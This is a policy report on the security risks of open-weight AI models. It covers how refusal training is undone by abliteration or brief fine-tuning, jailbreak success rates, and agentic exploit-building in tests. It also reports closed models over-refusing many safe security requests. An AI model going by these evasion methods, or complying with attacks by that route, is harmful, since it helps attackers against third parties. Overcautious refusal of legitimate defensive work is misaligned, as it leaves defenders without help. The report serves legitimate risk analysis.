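# National security risks from open-weight AI models with weak safeguards

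## What an open-weight model is and which safeguards its release removes

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer has put on the internet for anyone to download, run and alter. Most of the well-known ones are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and companies, universities and hobbyists use them for ordinary work. Governments worry about open-weight models because a capable one could help someone break into computer networks or work towards a biological weapon, and a developer that has given its model away can no longer see who is using it or stop them.

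### Weights, closed models and open ones

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the arithmetic turns a prompt into a sensible reply. Whatever the model can do is in the weights file. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from aicentral, puts the file at several hundred gigabytes for a model the size of Llama 4, which Meta published in 2025. A file that size fits on a hard drive sold in shops.

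A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, as are OpenAI's strongest. People use them through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers and get replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large group of experts, lists seven levels of access, from no outside access to releases with weights, training data and code all free to use. One intermediate level lets customers fine-tune a closed model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. It costs far less than the original training and, according to aicentral, takes hours on a single high-end chip. A customer who fine-tunes through an API still works on the developer's servers, under the developer's rules. The developer loses this control at the next level, where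 users can download the weights.

"Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight", although news reports use it for almost any model with public weights. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must also give an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes such an account. A few other projects do provide one, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2. The distinction matters less for security than the arguments over it suggest, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs its weights but not an account of its training data.

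### Which safeguards survive

Developers train some safeguards into a model's weights. Others, called system-level safeguards, rely on software and staff outside the model and include filters, logs and account rules. Publishing the weights releases the trained safeguards with them, but not the system-level ones.

The earliest safeguard is to keep material on hacking or pathogens out of the training data, so that the model never properly learns it. The resulting gap in knowledge remains when the weights are released. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, says it did this with cyberattack material before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Someone with the right data and enough computing power can still try to train the model on what its developer left out.

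Later in development comes refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A downloaded copy also declines them unless someone changes it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this burdensome. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which this happened with common, harmless data. The framework is a joint product of the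 safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which publishes leading open-weight models.

The other safeguards depend on the developer operating the computers that run the model. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that read each prompt and reply and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish them with the weights, and a careful business may well use them, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Monitoring, identity checks and bans all require customers to have accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A copy of an open-weight model on a private server sends nothing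 back to its developer, so the developer has no logs to check and no accounts to ban.

Releasing a model's weights also limits how its developer can fix it later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which OpenAI could not roll back in this way. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version for those who want it, but an attacker has good reason to keep using the old one.

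| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | The model lacks certain knowledge | Survives, though further training can put some of it back |
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Present at download; anyone with the weights can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Block dangerous prompts and replies | Absent unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
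| Monitoring | The developer sees requests and can spot misuse | Lost |
| Identity checks | The developer can ask who a customer is | Lost |
| Bans | The developer closes the account | Lost |
| Patches | Reach every user of the service | Voluntary; the old version keeps working |
| Withdrawal | Ends access for everyone | Ends official distribution only; existing copies keep working |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also lists rate limits, which cap how much one customer can use a model, and the ability to investigate abuse afterwards. Releasing the weights removes both of these safeguards, as it does monitoring.

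Most open-weight models come with a licence, and some licences forbid particular uses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the allegation that military users ran Meta's open-weight models although the terms prohibited it, and concludes that legal protections give little practical security after release. A developer will struggle to enforce a licence if it cannot see breaches. Some licence conditions are commercial and have little to do with security. Under the Kimi K3.1 Pro licence, for example, companies that earn more than 20 million dollars a year by offering the model as a service need a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

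### One model on many servers

Most developers of open-weight models also run them as a service, which causes a good deal of confusion. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API from 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public library for AI models, on 4 November. Moonshot can filter prompts and close accounts on its own servers, but a copy on someone else's hardware never contacts those servers, so nothing Moonshot does there affects it. A developer's report that its service blocks nearly all dangerous requests, even if true, therefore applies only to the service.

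When a developer releases a model's weights, responsibility for security passes to whoever runs a copy. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 2 December, and Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026) notes that anyone who hosts or fine-tunes it is responsible for their own security. In joint guidance for businesses, Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" and recommend that firms add their own filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. This is sensible advice for a business such as a bank, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to remove the safeguards.

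Owners of large computers keep some control over the use of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that the biggest models need so much hardware and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors, and cloud companies that rent out the hardware can set their own rules. These limits may not last. Meta says its Muse Spark Open, released in October, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

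### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. People store the file, rehost it and build on it, and the developer has no list of who they are. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. Deleting the original models would not remove the modified versions that people have made from them. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, puts the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family at over 170,000.

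The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removing a model from Hugging Face or the code site GitHub a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. A motivated group will find another copy, so the developer has to make every safety decision before release. If a developer underestimates a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can add a filter the next week or withdraw the model. It can't do either to the copies of an open-weight model already in circulation.

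Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked, and the model would then carry the same risks as an open-weight release, without the preparation that can precede one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### Three situations that people confuse

An AI model can give a dangerous answer for at least three different reasons, which call for different remedies, though press coverage tends to treat them all as the same story.

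Sometimes the developer publishes a model that refuses very little, so a user can get an answer just by typing a request, without any technical skill. UK AISI found something close to this when it gave hacking tasks to two recent Chinese open-weight models. Their safeguards barely interfered, and when one model did refuse, a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal. In such cases, the developer could have made the safeguards stronger before release.

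In other cases the developer did train the model to refuse, and someone later removed the refusals by altering the weights. One common method is called abliteration. It takes some skill, but one person who has it can upload the result for everyone else. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". This count of search results doesn't measure how many of those models could do serious harm, but it does show that users who want a model without refusals can usually download one instead of making it themselves.

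A user jailbreaks a closed model by finding a prompt that gets it to answer a request it would normally refuse. This doesn't change the model's weights. It can still lead to harm, but the conversation takes place on the developer's servers, where the developer may notice it, ban the account and block similar prompts for all users.

Open-weight models can also be jailbroken. Mindgard, a security company, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and, by its own account, obtained instructions for explosives and chemical weapons. CBS News presented this as a weakness of open-weight models. Closed models share it, but because Kimi's weights are published, Moonshot cannot see the jailbreak being used in other people's copies or fix those copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model in private to find flaws that similar closed models share.

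### Who publishes open-weight models

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. As of early December 2026, the main families are Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.AI's GLM and DeepSeek's models, and according to 凤凰网, Chinese families hold most of the places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face. Recent versions include Qwen3.8 (August), Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. These companies' strong models may not all be open, and public leaderboards are a poor guide to which ones are. Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max, for example, joined the Arena ranking in November, and that ranking, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces, lists open and closed models together.

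American companies returned to open-weight development with several releases in the second half of 2026. Meta published the small Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security as one of the reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes models that Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released for business use. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, is the newest large American release, and Amazon says it beat every other open-weight model in the company's internal tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are older American families. The French company Mistral has released Large 4, also at the trillion-parameter scale.

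### What openness is good for

People choose open-weight models for reasons unrelated to evading safeguards. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines, which keeps confidential records in the building. Price is another reason. 凤凰网 cites a web-design test in which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with list prices of $4.40 and $50 respectively per million tokens (chunks of text) of output. No provider can change or retire the copy that users rely on, whereas customers had to rebuild their applications when Anthropic withdrew two Claude models from its API. Developers can adapt an open-weight model to a language that large companies neglect. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of UK AISI's work. Defenders use open-weight models too, and Hugging Face used one to investigate an attack on its servers. People disagree about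 whether openness also improves safeguards. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that it lets people discover and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that openness seemed to him at least as likely to make safeguards worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk.

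## The steps between a published model and a national security harm

Open-weight models are a security concern because people can use them to hurt third parties on a scale that courts and insurers can't put right afterwards. Officials worry about weapons that could kill thousands of people, attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and espionage. They also worry that no developer will see who is responsible. Governments may also care when companies that sell closed models lose customers to open-weight ones, but that loss is commercial and doesn't endanger anyone.

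To cause harm with a published model, someone has to run it, get it to comply, understand what it produces and, for a physical weapon, obtain materials and work with them. Each step stops some people but barely slows others, so the danger of a release depends on what was preventing people from causing harm before it.

### Amodei's two concerns

On 27 July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Dario Amodei explained his own worries in a post for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the post as an attempt to oppose bans while supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems. Critics had accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business, which Amodei denied. His argument is useful regardless of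 his motive because it separates two fears that people often conflate.

He worries most that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

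Amodei's secondary concern, and the one that depends on openness, is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk here, whichever country they come from, because their developers lose control of them. He adds that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

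The distinction works well for China, which has strong AI companies of its own, but less well for a government that could never train a leading model. A release gives that government's army a model it could not have built, and military users have allegedly run Meta's models in this way, against the licence terms. But everyone else can download the same file, so a release is unlikely to give any government the lasting superiority that Amodei fears most.

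### Which harmful tasks evaluators test

Governments worry about five groups of tasks: cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, influence operations, and military or surveillance work by states. Evidence on the last three is limited.

AI companies usually group radiological and nuclear weapons with biological and chemical ones under the abbreviation CBRN, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, does the same. There is little public evidence about nuclear work with open-weight models. A model can explain physics, but it can't supply the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs, and governments guard these materials closely.

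There is more evidence on influence operations, which are organised attempts to shift public opinion by deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. Researchers have documented real attempts at manipulation with AI, but the practice is not yet widespread. Tse and colleagues point out that a company running a closed model can put a watermark or other marker in its output, while people who run their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the marker out or strip it. This makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to tell what a machine wrote. It is much less clear how many more people would believe machine-written content as a result.

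The public evidence on military and surveillance uses consists largely of official statements. Amodei quotes Vice President Vance, who said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. In the quoted passage, Vance doesn't describe a particular case or say whether the models had open weights. Armies also do this work in secret, so outside researchers can't easily measure how much a model contributes.

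Evaluators concentrate on cyber operations and biological and chemical weapons. According to Zhang, nearly all the large developers' published safety policies name CBRN and offensive cyber abilities as triggers for extra precautions. One reason is that these misuses could plausibly cause mass casualties or very large financial losses. Another is that a model could supply much of what an attacker lacks. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can do the work itself, and testers can watch it try in a simulated network. Weapons work needs expert knowledge and a lot of troubleshooting, and testers can use questions and harmless laboratory tasks to check whether a model helps with these. Influence campaigns are harder to test because they have to change the minds of a large population, which nobody can reproduce in a laboratory.

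Evaluators therefore choose what to test based on convenience as well as danger. Bengio and colleagues note that even within CBRN, evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. A lack of test results on nuclear or military uses is very weak evidence about how dangerous those uses are.

### What a misuser needs

Getting the model and getting it to comply are usually the easy parts, since people can often download a version without refusals.

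Lack of skill is a more serious obstacle. Models still make mistakes that a competent person would catch at once, and a user who can't recognise a wrong answer may waste weeks on it. In cyber operations, a model can now do some of the skilled work itself by acting as an agent, running commands and reacting to the results without waiting for a person. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, the trade publication TechInformed reported. However, the testers had given the model a foothold in the network, and nobody was defending the network. A real attacker would also have to choose a target, get in, avoid detection and do something profitable or useful with whatever the model found.

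A physical weapon also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that these requirements still hold novices back, but models have begun to provide some of the practical know-how that people used to acquire only in a laboratory. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack and that stronger controls may be possible at later steps. If so, checks on who buys materials and equipment could reduce the risk more than a model's refusals.

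### The hardware for Kimi K3, and how to avoid buying it

Running a large model used to look like a strong barrier of its own. Kimi K3, the predecessor of the K3.1 Pro version described earlier, shows how large the barrier is and why it matters less than it seems. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and Moonshot published them in a format that uses 4 bits for each. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights take up:

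2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

To reply at a useful speed, a computer normally keeps all of this in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, a common accelerator in data centres, has 141 gigabytes:

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9, so ten accelerators

That leaves almost no room for the working memory the model needs during a conversation. The published files are also somewhat larger than the simple calculation suggests, at about 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to twelve chips. One user on Hugging Face reported running the model on sixteen H200s in two linked machines. The weights filled about 103 gigabytes of each chip's memory, and the system produced roughly 17 tokens a second for a single request.

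Other sources give different figures because they are written for different users. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, gives a minimum of eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, but that advice is for operators who want to serve the model efficiently. An attacker with a single target could manage with far fewer. Even so, sixteen H200s are well beyond what most individuals can afford.

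Most individuals don't need to buy the machines to run open-weight models, because hosting companies run the models on their own machines and charge by the token. Together AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepInfra, another host, says that the OpenRouter service connects customers to more than 15 providers of the model. CAISI and UK AISI allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on their simulated network. At Together AI's prices, an attempt that used all of them would cost at most $1,500, which assumes every token is charged as output.

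Someone content with the published version of one of the largest open models needs only an account with a hosting service to use it. This weakens the argument by Tse and colleagues that these models mainly help well-resourced attackers, though the argument still applies to people who want to retrain one or run it in complete privacy.

The account is a risk for the attacker because a host can inspect requests and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that specialist hosting companies know which models their customers use, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them. A general cloud company that rents out bare machines may not know that a customer is running a language model. DeepInfra advertises that it retains no customer data, which suits a law firm with confidential files but also leaves investigators less to examine after an attack.

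An attacker who wants to save money and stay private can choose a smaller model, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which needs neither a host nor a data centre. Smaller models are less capable, and how much that matters depends on the task.

### Novices, criminals and states

Novices attempting a cyberattack struggle mainly to know what to ask for and whether the result works, and a capable agent may reduce that difficulty considerably. Those attempting to make a biological or chemical weapon must also obtain materials and carry out unfamiliar laboratory work, where a model can only advise. Novices far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in their chance of success could matter.

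Criminal groups that already break into computer networks have the skills and usually the money they need, but they are short of skilled workers and time, and they want to avoid arrest. An open-weight model can do routine work for them at low cost, without a developer reading their requests. Bengio and colleagues find that AI has so far mostly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger. Groups that live off ransom have little reason to build a biological weapon, so the risk from them is mainly cyberattacks.

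States can buy AI chips, employ specialists and run laboratories, so a leading power gains the least from someone else's published model, although its intelligence services may like a tool that leaves no record with a foreign company. AI developers increasingly report that hackers with links to governments have used their models. Those hackers would not appear in such reports if they used a private copy of an open-weight model.

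Poorer states are in a different position, because a lack of expertise may be what limits their weapons programmes. In February 2026, as Zhang notes, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A future open-weight model of similar ability would raise the same doubt, and its developer could not deny such a government access.

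These three labels group together attackers who differ in important ways. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. A lone biologist with no funds and a rich extremist group with no biologist might both count as "low capability", yet a model that answers expert questions would help the group much more. A test result can't be interpreted unless the testers specify which attacker they have in mind. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables people with no expertise.

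### Marginal risk

A decision on whether to release an open-weight model should depend on its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do. Showing that the model can assist with an attack isn't enough, because almost any useful technology helps some criminals. Kapoor and colleagues introduced a framework for assessing marginal risk in February 2024. They ask analysts to describe the threat and the attacker, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The next steps are to give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state uncertainties and assumptions.

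The framework is a list of questions, but a simple formula expresses its central idea:

marginal risk = number of actors × chance of an attempt × change in the chance of success × harm

Suppose that 1,000 people might carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and that a successful attack does $100 million of damage. That makes ten attempts a year on average. Suppose also that attempts using a newly released model succeed 5% of the time. The table shows how the damage the model adds depends on the tool attackers would otherwise have used. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

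| Alternative to the new model | Chance of success with the alternative | Change with the new model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1% | 4 percentage points | $40 million |
| Older open-weight model | 3% | 2 percentage points | $20 million |
| Jailbroken closed model | 4.5% | 0.5 percentage points | $5 million |

The new model is equally capable in every row, but the estimate of its marginal risk varies by a factor of eight. People who disagree about open-weight models are often relying on assumptions from different rows without noticing.

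Comparing a model with a search engine is reasonable for judging whether AI in general has made attacks easier, but it overstates the effect of one release if attackers already have other models. Comparing it with an older open-weight model is closer to the real choice facing a developer, but can hide the combined effect of releases that come in quick succession. If eight releases each raise the chance of success by half a percentage point, each adds only $5 million a year in expected harm and looks minor beside the one before. Together they raise the chance from 1% to 5% and add $40 million a year.

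Comparing an open model with a jailbroken closed model avoids the assumption that closed models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues insist on this point because the safeguards on closed services also fail. But a closed developer may notice a jailbreak and block it, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. The privacy of running an open model could also encourage people who would never risk typing their plans into a monitored service. If the number of attempts rose from ten to twelve a year, the expected number of successes would go from 0.45 to 0.6, and the added harm would be $15 million, instead of $5 million if attempts stayed at ten. An analyst who keeps the number of attempts fixed in the formula would miss this increase.

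Defenders can also change the outcome. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for one cyber task, the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the new models too. The judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not strongly favour attackers. Those assumptions now need checking against much stronger models. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Anthropic's Amodei fears a wider gap between attack and defence in biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence against it would take years.

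Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stressed that the gaps left these studies insufficient to show an added risk but did not make them wrong. They also acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

The method is least reliable for very rare and very destructive attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone makes a serious attempt at a biological attack once every ten years, that a successful attack costs a trillion dollars, and that a new model raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. The added harm averages $100 million a year, more than in any row of the table. If the model makes no difference, the added harm is zero, and an experiment with a few hundred volunteers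 would be too small to distinguish the two cases.

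## How weak the safeguards are, at release and after modification

Researchers have tested the safeguards of recent open-weight models against plain requests, jailbreaks and changes to the weights. The results for plain requests seem contradictory, because the same model can refuse nearly everything in one test and nothing in another.

### Plain requests

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in 2026 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

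CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports opposite results from two cyber tests of the model. In one, CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with activities such as sabotage and evading security software, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. In the other, CAISI had the model work as an agent on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. Each task supplies a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. GLM-5.2 had up to 300 turns per task and never refused.

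The difference is most likely due to the wording. Bad intentions were explicit in the 30 requests, while the ExploitBench tasks resembled ordinary security work. Criminals have no reason to reveal their intentions, so the ExploitBench result is a better guide to what they would experience.

Z.AI released the next version, GLM-5.3, in August after a two-week delay for more safety testing, and tests of the model showed the same split. Anthropic found that it refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But it refused none of the offensive tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it in simulated attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Kimi K3's safeguards also "did not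 prevent" it from attempting cyber exploitation, according to the news site Forkast.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 430 software flaws. Each model received three separate requests per flaw, or 1,290 in total: to find and explain the flaw, to demonstrate that it is real, and to build a working exploit. GLM-5.3 refused none of them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro also refused none, though a filter at the company hosting it blocked ten.

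Defenders also need to understand flaws and test their fixes, so a good safeguard would not block all of this work. Three security experts therefore rated how close each demonstration would bring someone to a usable attack. The researchers counted the more dangerous demonstrations and all the exploits as risky, and everything else as safe.

| Model | Lower-risk demonstrations refused | Higher-risk demonstrations refused | Risky tasks completed |
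|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 4% | 13% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |

The last column covers only tasks whose success the researchers could check automatically. A model that agrees to help may still fail, but these open-weight models usually succeeded.

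The strictest closed models wrongly refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. Claude Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk demonstrations more often than higher-risk ones. Such refusals are why Hugging Face turned to open-weight models after the July attack on its servers. The experts also found the boundary hard to draw. When two of them rated the same demonstration, they put it on the same side 82% of the time.

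The results for biology questions were less extreme. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test can't establish how much the answers would help anyone.

### Common jailbreaks

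In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, published an early baseline comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so any filters on DeepSeek's service did not affect the results. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST.

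Because gpt-oss also has public weights, these numbers are not purely a comparison of open and closed models, though people often cite them as one. Much of the gap probably comes from how much work each developer put into refusal training.

DeepSeek's later V4 Pro had much the same weakness. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI describes sending it dangerous requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. One jailbreak that was already public, written for the previous DeepSeek model, worked without any changes.

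GLM-5.2 did considerably better. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best against each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. The level of detail matters because a jailbroken model sometimes complies but gives a vague or useless answer. An open-weight developer can evidently train a model to resist well-known jailbreaks, at least when the request is plainly malicious.

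Public jailbreaks are a mild test, however, because developers can train against them. When Anthropic tried other methods on GLM-5.3, a deceptive prompt succeeded 64% of the time and a technique that interferes with the model's reasoning succeeded 92% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's account should be treated with some caution because it sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's. But Irregular and CyberDualEval separately found that GLM-5.3 needed no jailbreak for technical cyber tasks.

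### Changing the weights

Anthropic also used abliteration on copies of GLM-5.3 and its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which cut their refusal rates to 6% and 14%, respectively. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. So an attacker loses little capability by removing the refusals.

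Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes.

CAISI did not test any altered models in its GLM-5.2 assessment. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. A good score on such a test therefore shows a business how an open-weight model will treat its ordinary users, but offers little reassurance about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

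Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes whether a model answers but leaves what it knows largely intact. A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. In refusal training, which comes later, the developer shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to decline similar requests. Whatever it learned earlier about hacking or pathogens is still in the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that developers find such knowledge hard to remove.

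Undoing refusals takes little training, which supports this explanation. If refusal training had erased the knowledge, an attacker would have to teach it to the model again, and a few dozen examples could contain only a small fraction of it. But a few dozen examples are enough to stop the model from refusing, and it can then use the knowledge it still has. The explanation also fits GLM-5.2's behaviour in CAISI's two cyber tests. The model had apparently learned to decline requests that sounded malicious, and a technical task with no stated motive didn't sound malicious.

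Removing refusals doesn't give a model new abilities. A model that was poor at virology will still be poor at it, even though it now answers questions it used to refuse. Weak refusals are therefore more dangerous in more capable models. Researchers are working on tamper-resistant training, which aims to make refusals and similar safeguards harder to undo.

### The same weakness in closed models

Closed models rely heavily on protections outside their weights. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals across the seven closed models they tested. In 5,586 of these (99.5%), a filter on the company's service stopped the work or the service switched to a different model. The models themselves declined in the other 28.

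The models might have refused some of the other tasks themselves, but a filter that acts immediately gives a model no chance to do so, and 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate. The older models provide better evidence of willingness. Claude Opus 4.8 never declined a task itself, and it used an average of about 247,000 tokens on a task before the filter stopped it. The average for GPT-5.6 Terra was about 367,000. In 12 cases, one of these two models had already produced a working demonstration or exploit before the refusal. Both were clearly willing to do work that their developers' filters were meant to prevent.

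Without those filters, a stolen copy might behave much like the open-weight models in the same test. The difference between closed models that refuse and open ones that comply therefore comes largely from how the models are delivered.

Ordinary-sounding context can also weaken a closed model's refusals. When the researchers added a line to 50 of the tasks presenting the work as a student's assignment, GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it also refused more safe requests than before.

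Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can also weaken the models' safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. The attack also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Gomes argues that restricting the publication of weights addresses only one route to the problem and leaves the underlying weakness in place.

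Keeping the weights private doesn't make refusal training more robust. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and unlike an open-weight developer, a closed one can still screen customers' training examples or stop offering fine-tuning.

### Hostile instructions hidden in emails and documents

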